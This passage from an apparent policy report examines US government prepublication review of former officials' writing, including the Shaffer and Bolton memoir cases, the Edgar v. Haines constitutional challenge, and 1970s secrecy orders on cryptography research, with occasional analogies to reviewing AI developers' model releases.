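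Volume may not be the only cause of delay. In 1983 the Defense Department reviewed about 17,000 books, articles, speeches and other items, not counting the Army's, and took an average of 18 working days to review a book. In 1987 it reviewed only about 12,500 items but took 47 days, though the two surveys may not have counted items in the same way.

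## Two books cleared by one reviewer and stopped by another

Anthony Shaffer and John Bolton each satisfied the official reviewing his memoir, but other officials then objected. The officials who objected to Shaffer's book worked for agencies that had not previously seen it. In Bolton's case, they worked in the same White House as his first reviewer, who suspected them of acting for political reasons.

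### The Pentagon buys a print run

Shaffer worked for the DIA as a civilian while serving in the Army Reserve, which sent him to Afghanistan twice. In March 2009 he told his Army Reserve superiors that he was writing a book about the war, and they explained how to comply with the security rules. In December, one of their lawyers wrote that, as he understood it, Shaffer had used only unclassified information and open sources. An assistant division commander approved the manuscript of *Operation Dark Heart* on January 4, 2010, and Shaffer sent it to St. Martin's Press the next month.

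Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out this history in *Anthony Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency, et al* (2015). The record contained no explanation of why Shaffer had submitted the manuscript only to the Army Reserve. The DIA obtained a copy before the planned August 31 release, and it and the CIA both concluded that the book contained classified information. The Army Reserve withdrew its approval on August 6, but St. Martin's had already printed the book.

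The government said the wrong people had done the first review. Schneier on Security's *Details Removed from Book at Request of U.S. Department of Defense* (2010) quotes an AFP report in which a Pentagon spokesman said the manuscript contained classified information that "had not been properly reviewed" by the military and the spy agencies. This is plausible, because the two Army reviewers belonged to a training division and could hardly have known which details of intelligence work the DIA or the CIA considered secret. But Shaffer had followed his superiors' guidance, and Collyer called him "assiduous" in complying with his secrecy agreements.

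Shaffer, the publisher and the Pentagon negotiated through August and September. They rewrote some passages and blacked out everything they could not agree on, leaving redactions on about 250 of the book's 320 pages. *Pentagon Delays Publication of New Book* (Aftergood, 2010) reported that the Pentagon was considering whether to buy and destroy the first printing, and it later did. It paid $47,000 for 9,500 copies, according to the Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor's *Operation Dark Heart joins list of banned books*, or $47,500 according to Publishers Weekly. The publisher pulped the copies while military officials watched.

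They were too late to get every copy. St. Martin's had already sent out as many as 100 uncensored advance copies, and one sold for more than $2,000, according to Federal News Network's *Secrets in plain sight in censored book's reprint*. The New York Times bought another and compared it with the censored edition. ProPublica called some of the deleted secrets "not so secret". The reviewers had blacked out "the Fort", a familiar nickname for the NSA's headquarters, and the fact that "Sigint" stands for signals intelligence. The CIA's ban on sharing early drafts is meant to prevent such comparisons.

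### What Shaffer won in court

Shaffer sued in December 2010. In 2012, while the case was pending, he asked the Defense Department's review office to look at the book again for a foreign edition. Of the 433 passages blacked out in 2010, the office cleared 198. Shaffer accepted substitute wording for another 73 and agreed to delete 139, which left 23 in dispute. The office described the information in the 198 passages as "properly declassified", so some of it may have been secret in 2010. Even so, the office reversed nearly half of the cuts just over two years later.

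Shaffer argued that the remaining 23 passages repeated information the government had already released in his 2006 testimony to a House committee and in the account of his service that supported his Bronze Star. The review office asked him to identify exactly where each detail appeared in his public sources. He replied that he needed an uncensored copy of his book to do that, because he could not remember everything the government had blacked out.

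In March 2013 Shaffer gave the government links to the testimony and to a transcript of the hearing. The government did not admit that it had released the testimony until August 2014, after he named the DIA official who had given him the cleared text. Collyer blamed the delay on the government's "blinkered approach", since it had access to the files and the officials but had not consulted them.

She had ordered the government to give her the whole book, with the passages it still considered classified highlighted in yellow (FAS 2014). In 2015 she ruled that Shaffer could publish the testimony but upheld the other remaining cuts, including those based on the Bronze Star account. The uncensored copies for sale online made no difference, because the government had not officially released them. Shaffer filed a notice of appeal that June, according to FAS's collection of case documents, *Anthony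 Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency, et al*.

Collyer's ruling supports the DIA more than the newspaper's examples suggest. She was openly annoyed with the government, but after reading its reasons for each cut, she found a serious risk to intelligence sources and methods. She did so without hearing from Shaffer's lawyers on the classified evidence, and under *McGehee* she had to defer to the government's judgment about harm.

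### Bolton's book, step by step

Bolton was President Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019. He submitted his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff he had led. Ellen Knight, a career official on loan from the National Archives, oversaw its review.

The dates below come mainly from court opinions and filings, including a September 2020 letter from Knight's lawyer, Kenneth Wainstein, to both sides in *United States v. John Bolton* (2020).

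| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 30, 2019 | Bolton's lawyer submits the manuscript |
| January 23, 2020 | Knight replies that it appears to contain "significant amounts of classified information" |
| March 9 | Bolton submits a revised version |
| March 27 | Knight asks for more changes |
| April 27 | Knight tells Bolton she has no more changes, but that the process is not over |
| April 28 | Knight tells the NSC's lawyers that the book is ready to clear, and they tell her to wait |
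| May 2 | Michael Ellis, a political appointee, begins a second review |
| May 7 | Knight tells Bolton that the process is "ongoing" |
| June 7 | Press reports reveal that Bolton is going ahead with publication |
| June 8 | The NSC's chief lawyer writes that the book still contains classified information |
| June 9 | Ellis completes his initial review |
| June 16 | The government sues Bolton |
| June 20 | Judge Royce Lamberth refuses to block publication |
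| June 23 | The book goes on sale |
| October 1 | Lamberth allows the lawsuit to continue |
| January 14, 2021 | Lamberth lets Bolton look for evidence of bad faith |
| June 2021 | The Justice Department drops the lawsuit |

The publisher had planned to release the book on March 17, according to the American Booksellers Association's *Judge Denies Trump Administration's Request to Halt Publication of Bolton Book*. Knight's review was slow because it was thorough. She and a colleague each read the manuscript of more than 500 pages four times. They raised concerns about hundreds of passages and searched the public record to see what the government had already disclosed. Knight met Bolton four times, for 14 hours in total. A third official, who had not worked on the review, then read the final version and agreed that nothing classified was left.

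Bolton's secrecy agreement gave the government thirty working days to make an initial response, and Knight took 24 calendar days. As with Marchetti's book, the deadline applied only to the initial response.

### Two accounts of the second review

The government presented the second review as a check by people who knew more. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020) said that Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, had read the version Knight approved and thought it still contained classified information. O'Brien asked Ellis, the NSC's senior director for intelligence programs, to examine it. Ellis regularly saw more highly sensitive intelligence reports than Knight did, and he found material at every level of classification. Senior intelligence officials supported him in sworn statements. The government's original complaint, as quoted by Good Morning America,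 also noted that the administration Bolton had served was still in office, which might make his account of its foreign policy more sensitive than an older memoir.

By Knight's account, nobody told her about this review while it was going on. When she asked why the clearance letter was late, the NSC's lawyers said they were busy with the pandemic. She learned the real reason on June 10 from Justice Department lawyers who were preparing to sue. Ellis received his training in classifying information that same day, after he had finished his review. The government replied that he had checked his work after the training and had not changed his mind.

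Knight objected mainly that Ellis had done the wrong kind of review. He seemed to have marked anything that also appeared in a classified record, as if the book were a government document. She gave the example of a president's meeting with a foreign leader. The official notes are classified, but an author may mention the topics discussed if the press secretary has told reporters what they were. Ellis's method would have treated those topics as classified. He marked hundreds of passages, including some that contained only Bolton's opinions.

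White House and Justice Department lawyers then spent 18 hours in meetings over five days trying to persuade Knight to sign a statement for the lawsuit. She refused to sign the draft, which described the dispute as a disagreement between experts. When she suggested that "the most powerful man in the world" had demanded the lawsuit, several of the lawyers agreed, according to Wainstein. Her superiors had promised her a permanent job at the NSC, but after she refused they told her it was no longer possible.

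John Eisenberg, the NSC's chief lawyer, denied any political motive. In a letter quoted in emptywheel's *A Tale of Two National Security Advisors*, he called the review "a good faith effort to protect national security information" and accused Bolton of selling secrets for profit.

Knight was defending her own work, and nobody cross-examined her. But she also said things that hurt Bolton's case. She had never told him he could publish, and she rejected his lawyer's early suggestions that politics had influenced her team. She is therefore more credible about how the second review happened than about whether she had missed anything.

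Lamberth agreed with the government that the manuscript contained properly classified information, some of which the government had classified before Bolton authorised publication. He based this finding on classified evidence that the government let him read in private, but he had seen only a selection of passages and no reply from Knight's team. Knight may have missed a few passages while Ellis marked far too many. Wainstein conceded that Ellis might have noticed some real problems, but argued that a meeting with Knight could have settled them within hours.

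### Why the injunction failed

A week before the release date, the government asked Lamberth, a judge on the same US District Court for the District of Columbia as Collyer, to stop publication. Lamberth agreed in his June 20 order, *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), that the government would probably win, because Bolton had probably disclosed classified information and he had left the review without telling anyone instead of going to court. Lamberth was unimpressed by complaints about the four-month wait, saying that many Americans could not renew a passport in that time.

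But the government also had to show that an injunction would prevent irreparable harm, and by then it could not. The publisher had shipped more than 200,000 copies in the United States and thousands more abroad. Newspapers had printed reviews, and a CBS reporter had brought a copy to the White House. Lamberth refused to order the "nationwide seizure and destruction of a political memoir". He also refused the government's narrower request to stop further distribution, such as the audiobook, reasoning that anyone with a copy could post the contents online from a coffee shop.

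Because an injunction would have been useless, Lamberth did not need to decide whether the First Amendment forbade it. He might have granted one in May, before the books left the warehouse. The government said it learned only on June 7 that Bolton was going ahead with publication, but Knight had repeatedly reminded the NSC's lawyers of the June 23 release date and warned that Bolton might be planning around that date.

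A judge would face the same difficulty if asked to block an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. If officials doubt that a court could help them after a release, they have a strong reason to stop it beforehand, even on thin evidence.

### What Bolton had promised

Bolton then asked Lamberth to throw out the lawsuit. He argued that he had to submit only writing that he knew, or had reason to believe, contained intelligence under special access controls. Lamberth rejected this in his October opinion, also titled *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020). Form 4414 also required review of any description of activities related to such intelligence, whatever the author believed. A detailed book about the national security adviser's work would always contain such a description. Bolton also had to wait for written permission before showing the text to anyone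 without the right clearance, including his publisher.

Standard Form 312, the general secrecy form, was less strict. Lamberth held that it did not require prepublication review. Signers had to get permission before disclosing classified information, and to check if they were unsure whether information was classified. But a signer who disclosed classified information without permission, even by accident, had broken the agreement.

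Bolton could not negotiate the terms of either form. Lamberth accepted this but enforced the terms because the wording was clear and Bolton had taken the job voluntarily. An AI developer that negotiates a testing agreement with the government has more say over what it promises, and could insist on a written rule about when a review ends.

The Yale Journal on Regulation called the opinion a "strong reaffirmation" of prepublication review. But the ruling came early in the case, when Lamberth had to assume that the government's allegations were true and had not yet considered whether the White House had behaved properly.

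### Bad faith as a defence

He turned to that question in January 2021, in *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2021). The government sought the book's profits through a constructive trust, as it had in *Snepp*. Judges grant this remedy on grounds of fairness and may refuse it to a party with "unclean hands", meaning one that has acted in bad faith in the same matter. Lamberth held that Bolton could use this defence. If Bolton proved that Trump or senior White House officials had deliberately delayed the review or tried to influence what was classified, the government could lose its claim to the profits.

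The government argued that Bolton had given up such defences by publishing without suing first. Three rulings by federal judges in Virginia, one of them against Edward Snowden, supported this view. Lamberth disagreed with all three. He reasoned that if authors could never raise the issue, the government would face "effectively no consequences" for reviewing books in bad faith.

He also saw a problem with telling authors to sue first. A court may refuse to hear the case until the agency has finished its review, so an agency that never finishes could keep an author out of court. He had criticised Bolton in June 2020 for not suing, but by January he recognised that a lawsuit might not have worked.

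The victory was limited. Lamberth would not let Bolton seek evidence that the government had classified passages improperly, because he had already settled that question using the secret evidence. Bolton would have to start his search for evidence of bad faith with the most junior officials likely to know something, and he would need permission for each further stage. Proving bad faith would not have protected him from other claims, such as one for damages.

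No court decided whether the White House had acted in bad faith. In June 2021 the Justice Department, by then under President Biden, dropped the lawsuit and its claim to Bolton's profits.

### Did reviewers favour friendly authors?

Knight's account is the most detailed evidence of political interference in a review. Her staff completed more than 135 reviews during her two years at the NSC, and in every case she knew of except Bolton's, her office decided on its own whether to clear the work. The NSC's political appointees controlled the correspondence only in Bolton's case. When Bolton's lawyer asked her to review the chapter on Ukraine first, so that it could come out during Trump's impeachment trial, Ellis told her to hold off replying. Ellis and another lawyer also told her to discuss her dealings with Bolton by telephone instead of email.

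Bolton's book arguably deserved a second review by someone with wider access, whatever his politics, because few authors had known so many recent secrets. But that does not explain why the White House hid the second review from the official in charge of the first.

The CIA faced similar complaints. In 2012 The Washington Post reported that the agency had opened an internal inquiry into whether its review board was cutting critics' work more heavily than the work of authors who defended the agency. The CIA took the complaints seriously enough to investigate, but that does not mean they were true.

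Courts had also heard claims of selective enforcement. In 1980 the government asked for the profits from books by Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had set out to expose hundreds of the agency's officers and agents. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to award them without a fuller examination of Agee's claim that the government enforced its secrecy agreements for political reasons. Lamberth relied on this decision in Bolton's favour, reasoning that if even Agee could raise such a defence, Bolton could too.

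Reviewers do clear critical books. Lamberth cited the memoir of former defence secretary Robert Gates, who criticised the Obama administration while it was still in office. But publication does not show that reviewers treated a critic the same as a supporter. A fair test would compare how long reviewers took and how much they cut for critics and supporters writing about similar subjects.

The two cases call for different remedies. A rule making one clearance final for the whole government would have protected both authors, but it would also have let Shaffer publish passages that a judge later found dangerous. Earlier consultation with the DIA and the CIA would have served Shaffer better, but it would not have helped Bolton, because his second reviewer worked for the same organisation as the first and had known about the book from the start.

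### New penalties since 2025

Passing review did not protect some authors from later punishment. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered officials to revoke any security clearances still held by Bolton and by former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter in 2020. The letter suggested that Russia might be behind the release of emails said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The order cited Bolton's memoir, and it acknowledged that the signers had sent their letter to the CIA's review board before publishing it. Trump accused the signers of using their status as former intelligence officials to influence an election, which the board does not review for.

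In a case separate from the dispute over the published book, Bolton was criminally charged in October 2025 for allegedly sending national defence information to relatives and keeping it at home. The New York Times, as quoted by emptywheel, reported that investigators were looking at emails Bolton had apparently sent to people helping him gather material for the memoir. Knight's review covered only the manuscript, so it could not have cleared those emails.

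## Edgar v. Haines, the challenge to the whole system

Shaffer and Bolton each fought over one book, but in April 2019 five former officials sued the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and the ODNI over the review rules themselves. They asked a federal court in Maryland to declare the rules unconstitutional and to stop the agencies from enforcing them. Their lawyers came from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

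The plaintiffs' complaint, which Justia's *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019) reproduces in full, is the most complete record of delay and vague standards in prepublication review. The courts dismissed the case before either side had to produce evidence, so nobody tested the plaintiffs' accounts at trial. But Judge George Hazel, who ruled against them in *Edgar v. Coats* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2020), wrote that their allegations about the system's breadth and failings "do not appear inaccurate or implausible".

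### What happened to the five authors

Mark Fallon, a former investigator with the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, wrote *Unjustifiable Means*, a book about the Bush administration's interrogation policies. In June 2016 the Defense Department's review office told him by telephone that review was "voluntary". In October a department official who had noticed the book on Amazon told him it was required. He submitted the manuscript on January 4, 2017, and the office finished its own review within a week. It then sent the book to other agencies, which it refused to name. Fallon got his answer on August 25, 233 days after he submitted the manuscript, and the other agencies accounted for at least 226 of those days.

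The reviewers made 113 cuts, some to material from unclassified congressional reports and others to news articles Fallon had cited. He thought all of them unjustified but accepted them, because senior officials were talking about bringing back torture and he wanted to publish while the book could still influence the debate. His publisher had threatened to cancel the contract and told him that books by government officials were "not worth it". He later waited six months for clearance of a single book chapter, and he has turned down invitations to write about breaking news.

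Timothy Edgar, a lawyer who had worked on civil liberties at the ODNI, submitted a book on surveillance in October 2016. The ODNI sent it to the CIA and the NSA, and he could not reach the reviewers at either agency. The review took three months. Some of the cuts concerned events after he had left government, and others concerned widely discussed facts. He did not appeal, because he had already moved publication from spring to autumn and wanted to stay on good terms with the people who would review his next manuscript. A developer that submits each new model to the same testers would have a similar reason not to complain. Edgar says review has led him to drop some pieces and write others differently.

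Richard Immerman waited almost three months just to learn that the ODNI had referred part of his history of the CIA to the CIA. He had cited public sources for everything the CIA cut, and the ODNI gave him no explanation. He appealed and got most of the deleted text restored. The whole process took ten months. He has since put aside academic articles and op-eds he had considered writing.

Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, submitted nine books for review, and the CIA usually took less than two months. But it took eleven months to review *Whistleblower at the CIA* in 2017, and told him to remove passages about drone strikes that he had based on press reports. He believes the CIA wanted to avoid embarrassment. In his next manuscript, he left out public information about Gina Haspel, then the agency's director, to avoid another dispute.

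Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine Corps officer, had published more than a dozen opinion pieces and a memoir about sexual violence and misogyny in the military. She had never submitted any of her writing for review, so reviewers had neither delayed nor cut it. She learned of her duty to submit it just before the memoir was published, from the lawyers who brought this lawsuit. She did not plan to submit future work either, and she risked punishment for writing that she was certain contained no secrets.

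Lawyers chose these five plaintiffs, so their experiences may be worse than average. The complaint also mentions other writers. Michael Richter, a former intelligence officer, waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to decide an appeal about one sentence. Thomas Reed Willemain wrote a memoir partly to improve the NSA's image, and the agency still cut a fact it had already declassified in a court filing. His case suggests that reviewers cut too much even when they have no reason to punish the author.

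### Four agencies, four sets of rules

The plaintiffs also complained that the rules were hard to understand and differed between agencies. The table compares the agencies' rules for former staff, as the Fourth Circuit described them in 2021. The appeal deadlines come from the complaint.

| Agency | What authors must submit | Time for review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that "mentions CIA or intelligence data or activities", or covers a subject on which the author saw classified information | 30 days as a general rule | Within the CIA, no binding deadline |
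| Defense Department | Official information about military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" to the department | Authors should submit articles 10 working days before publication, and books 30 | Within the department, no binding deadline |
| NSA | Material whose compliance with the release rules "is in doubt" | Goal of 25 days | Within the NSA, firm deadline |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses the ODNI, the intelligence agencies or "national security" | 30 calendar days, if resources allow | Within the ODNI, no binding deadline |

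A retired NSA analyst can therefore decide that an article about foreign policy raises no doubt and need not be submitted, while a retired ODNI analyst must submit the same article. But under the NSA's rule, information in the public domain is not automatically unclassified or approved for release, so an author who relies on a newspaper can still be in doubt.

Agencies also differ in their grounds for objecting. NSA reviewers check a text against the agency's "corporate messaging standards" as well as its classification rules. The ODNI's 2016 instruction bars publications from using "anonymous sourcing" or information from "known leaks", which would rule out citing much ordinary reporting on intelligence. The Defense Department has a "policy review" for conflicts with government policy, though the two sides disagreed about whether some of its rules applied to former staff.

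These differences matter most when one agency refers a manuscript to another. Edgar's book went through three agencies, and the complaint alleges that agencies receiving referrals do not disclose their standards. Authors may also struggle to find out what they promised. According to a document it released to the ACLU and the Knight Institute, the CIA will not give authors copies of the secrecy agreements they signed, even though the agreements are typically unclassified.

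### The constitutional argument

The First Amendment argument, as the ACLU's *Brief for Appellants* (2020) presents it, has four premises:

1. In *Snepp*, the Supreme Court decided what the government could take from an author who deliberately avoided review. It did not decide whom an agency may require to submit writing, what they must submit, what reviewers may cut, or how long they may take.
2. A rule that forbids people to publish without official permission is a prior restraint, and specifically a licensing scheme.
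3. A licensing scheme is constitutional only if officials follow "narrow, objective, and definite standards", which the Supreme Court required for parade permits in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), and only if it has procedural safeguards like those in *Freedman*.
4. The four agencies' rules have neither, so they violate the First Amendment.

The plaintiffs had a second argument in case the court followed *Snepp* and treated them as government employees. They objected to this treatment because they had left the government, but on appeal they accepted it and reserved their objection for a higher court. They relied on *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), which concerned a ban on federal employees accepting payment for speeches and articles. The Supreme Court held that a rule deterring many employees from speaking needs a stronger justification than punishing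 one employee does. The government must show that the harm is real, that the rule will reduce it, and that this benefit outweighs the interests of the speakers and their audiences.

The authors argued that the agencies could not show this. They said that review does not stop deliberate leaks, so it could prevent only accidental disclosures by people trying to obey the rules, and criminal law already gave those people a strong reason to be careful. The brief also quotes Stansfield Turner, whose evidence as CIA director had helped the government win *Snepp*. After leaving the agency, he told Congress that CIA and NSA reviews were "susceptible to abuse", and that extending review to other agencies would do more harm than good.

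This argument does not adequately account for accidental disclosure, since fear of prosecution does not help an author recognise a sensitive detail. The authors' objection to the rules' breadth was stronger, because an agency can check for accidental disclosures without reading everything a former employee writes about national security.

The plaintiffs argued under the Fifth Amendment that the review rules were too vague. The government may not punish people under a rule so unclear that an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are stricter when a rule affects speech, because people unsure of the limit will avoid saying things that are legal. The plaintiffs said that phrases such as "relates to" and "might be based upon" left them unsure what to submit, and that equally loose standards for cutting text let reviewers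 treat similar books differently.

### Why the authors lost

Hazel dismissed the case in April 2020. He called the attempt to apply *Freedman* "simply untenable in light of *Snepp*". In his view, the Supreme Court had already decided that the law of prior restraint does not apply when an agency reviews its former employees' writing to protect classified information. On that view, the agencies did not have to meet *Freedman*'s deadlines or go to court themselves. Their rules had only to be reasonable, which he called a "low threshold".

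The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in Just Security's *A District Court Endorses a Broken Prepublication Review System* that the ruling should trouble even people who consider the current system constitutional. In their brief, they pointed out that under Hazel's reading of *Snepp*, the system's growth since 1980 had almost no bearing on whether it was legal.

Hazel also rejected the vagueness claim. He thought the authors understood the rules and that their real objection was to how much the rules covered. He added that anyone who was unsure could ask the agency's review office, and cited the paragraph of the complaint about Fallon's telephone call. But the office told Fallon in that call that review was voluntary, so the call is poor evidence that authors could get reliable advice.

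A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal in June 2021. Judge Paul Niemeyer's opinion nonetheless rejected the agencies' argument that the authors lacked standing, the kind of injury that lets someone sue. The authors had plausibly alleged that the rules led them to censor themselves, and reasonably deciding not to write an article counts as an injury. Other authors can therefore challenge review rules without first having a manuscript rejected.

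Niemeyer held that the authors had waived any challenge to the duty to submit, but he still considered their complaints about how review worked. He quoted part of the *Treasury Employees* test. But he reasoned that *Snepp* had already established the government's compelling interest in secrecy, so the agencies only had to show that review was a "reasonable and effective" way to serve that interest. He did not ask them for evidence that former employees would disclose secrets by accident without review.

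He rejected each of the authors' four objections:

- **Too much material.** The agencies had to see anything that might contain a secret, since authors could include one without realising it.
- **Too many people.** Even an employee with no clearance might learn something sensitive at work.
- **Too many grounds for cuts.** Readers could take a former official's account of a press report, or of events after the official left, as confirmation that it was true.
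- **No firm deadlines.** The agencies had set targets, and a few slow reviews did not make the rules unconstitutional for everyone.

Niemeyer's weakest answer was on deadlines. He acknowledged that a long delay could leave a work of interest only to historians, but he wrote that the complaint did not generally show agencies missing their targets. The complaint did quote the CIA inspector general's forecast that reviewing a book-length manuscript would take more than a year. The CIA's rule allows extra time for long works, so a review that long might not break it, but such a flexible target gives authors little protection.

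The authors also hurt their case by bringing a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written instead of its use against one person. They had to show that a substantial number of the rule's applications were unconstitutional, so Niemeyer did not need to decide whether eight months was too long for Fallon's book. An author who sued over one delayed manuscript would not have to meet that requirement.

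Niemeyer accepted that some phrases were vague in the abstract and that there might be "close cases". He thought the phrases were clear enough in context because each referred to an identifiable kind of information. A former intelligence officer should know whether an article "pertains to" national security. This argument is persuasive for a memoir about spying, but less so for Bhagwati's writing about harassment in the Marines, which pertained to "military matters" but was unlikely to contain secrets.

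The two courts rejected different premises of the plaintiffs' argument. Hazel denied that the ordinary law on licensing speech applied to former officials. On appeal, the plaintiffs accepted the employee test but failed to persuade Niemeyer that the rules went further than was reasonable. His opinion never mentions *Freedman*, but by accepting targets in place of deadlines, he allowed review to continue without that case's safeguards.

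Both judges relied on the authors' relationship with the government. Hazel quoted a 1995 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Aguilar*, which distinguished people who voluntarily accept a duty of confidentiality from "unwilling members of the public". Restrictions on the second group must meet stricter tests. An AI developer that had not accepted such a duty could argue that it belonged in that group.

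On May 23, 2022, the Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision. That left the decision binding on federal trial courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA, the Pentagon and the NSA have their headquarters. The refusal did not mean that the justices agreed with the decision.

### Suing over a single passage

Judge Hazel pointed out that none of the five plaintiffs had asked a court to review a particular cut. Two earlier cases show what an author who does ask can argue.

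Danny Stillman, a former employee of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, wrote a book about China's nuclear weapons programme. The government refused to clear parts of it, and a trial judge ruled that his lawyer should be able to see the disputed material in order to argue about it. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed that order. It told the judge to try first to decide from the government's private explanation whether the information was properly classified, and to consider the lawyer's access only if that proved impossible. An author in this position can still argue that the government's reasons are inadequate, but may have to do so without reading them.

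Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, wanted her memoir to include the dates of her service before 2002. A CIA letter about her pension had stated them, and a member of Congress had placed the letter in the public Congressional Record. She argued that the CIA could therefore no longer treat the dates as secret. In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against her because the agency itself had not released the letter to the public. Courts had applied the same rule to Marchetti's book, and Collyer later applied it to Shaffer's.

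Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and Fallon all complained of cuts to information from public sources. Under *Wilson*, many of those complaints would have failed, although Immerman and Fallon could have had more success with material the government itself had published.

### A common policy, seven years later

Hazel suggested that the authors take their complaints to the branches of government that make policy. In May 2017, the House and Senate intelligence committees had already told the Director of National Intelligence to write a policy for all the intelligence agencies within 180 days. The policy had to produce "timely, reasoned, and impartial decisions that are subject to appeal". Each agency would have to specify who must submit work, what kinds of information require review, and how to refer manuscripts to other agencies. The committees also recommended limiting review to material that might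 reasonably contain, or derive from, classified information the author obtained through work with the intelligence agencies.

The deadline passed in late 2017. When the authors filed their appeal brief in August 2020, there was still no policy.

Meanwhile the ACLU and the Knight Institute were obtaining records through Freedom of Information Act requests they had made between 2016 and 2018. The ACLU says on its page about the Fourth Circuit case that the agencies released thousands of documents, and it used them to build an interactive chart of the agencies' different rules. The records included the inspector general's draft report, so although the lawsuit did not change the law, it made the CIA's own description of its backlog public.

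The common policy, Intelligence Community Directive 711, appeared in July 2024, more than seven years after Congress asked for it. Its "fully-informed person" test is narrower than the ODNI's earlier requirement that authors submit anything that discussed national security. But the ODNI pointed out an exception in its 2025 memo. If authors have previously disclosed protected intelligence without permission or broken an agency's review rules, an agency may require them to submit all their unofficial writing related to intelligence. The exception could apply to Goodman because he had published op-eds without review and received at least six warning letters from the CIA.

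The directive was still on ODNI's list in July 2026, but it may change. According to a notice on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* page in June 2026, the intelligence agencies' policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". Under the directive, each agency runs its own prepublication reviews. The DIA, for example, tells current and former staff to submit their work under the directive, but one of its own offices manages the reviews.

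## Review of people who had signed nothing: cryptography papers and the H-bomb article

Unlike Snepp and the *Edgar* plaintiffs, most AI developers have signed no secrecy agreement. They are more like the mathematicians, inventors and journalists whose technical work the government tried to hold back in the late 1970s, even though they had produced it without access to secrets.

In testimony included in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Justice Department lawyer H. Miles Foy described the government's options against people who had signed nothing. A well-drafted criminal law could forbid a sufficiently dangerous disclosure. Without one, the government could sometimes get an injunction, either because the disclosure would gravely endanger national defence or because the person had an agreement or special relationship with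 the government. Foy said "the Government may have no remedy at all" against a stranger if there was no such law and no extraordinary danger.

### The secrecy order on George Davida's invention

Until the 1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had the science of codes largely to itself. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford worked out how two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA considered the technique classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without using classified material.

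*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists several reasons the agency had to worry. Foreign governments might adopt codes the agency could not easily break, or learn from published papers that their existing codes were weak. Research might also expose flaws in American codes, and some of the government's coding machines dated from soon after the Second World War.

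In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography papers at a symposium might break the arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Even so, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped distributing a paper while lawyers looked into it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student the university might not pay to defend him, so his faculty adviser presented his work.

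The symposium went ahead and nobody faced charges. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal opinion that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed privately. Researchers did not learn of the opinion for 21 months, until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980.

By then the NSA had used a different law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, to restrict George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida had invented a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers, and a university foundation had applied for a patent. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. He could discuss the invention only with federal agents, and faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal.

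The order also came too late. Davida's department may already have sent a technical report on the work to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. He still had to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have brought his colleagues under the order. He worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, acknowledged that the foundation did not use the formal procedure for challenging the order. Instead, the university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) for help, and newspapers across the country reported the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June with a one-paragraph notice. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order an "attempt to hold the line that had clearly already been passed by", and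 said a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision.

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against three Seattle inventors of a cheap voice scrambler. Its staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security", according to the internal history that Schneier (2021) quotes in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. The Patent Office lifted this order after almost six months, nine days before the first anniversary of the inventors' application. A reader commented on Schneier's post that the inventors would have lost all their foreign patent rights if they had waited past the anniversary for permission to file abroad. Inman complained that the publicity had helped them sell the device.

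Both orders were possible only because the inventors sought patents. If Davida had published in academic journals instead, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The law therefore restrained people who had submitted their work to the government, while others could publish similar work freely. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, although the military's patent board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 of them in forty years.

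### Voluntary review

In a public speech in 1979, Inman warned that open publication of cryptography research was harming national security, and said the NSA would seek a law to limit it unless someone found another solution, according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s *Codes, Keys, and Conflicts* (1994). The NSA's proposals would have made it a crime to publish a cryptography article without a licence from the agency.

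At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. This was one reason it rejected compulsory review. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review, which would work as follows:

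1. The NSA consults the professional societies and announces which research areas it wants to see.
2. Authors send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
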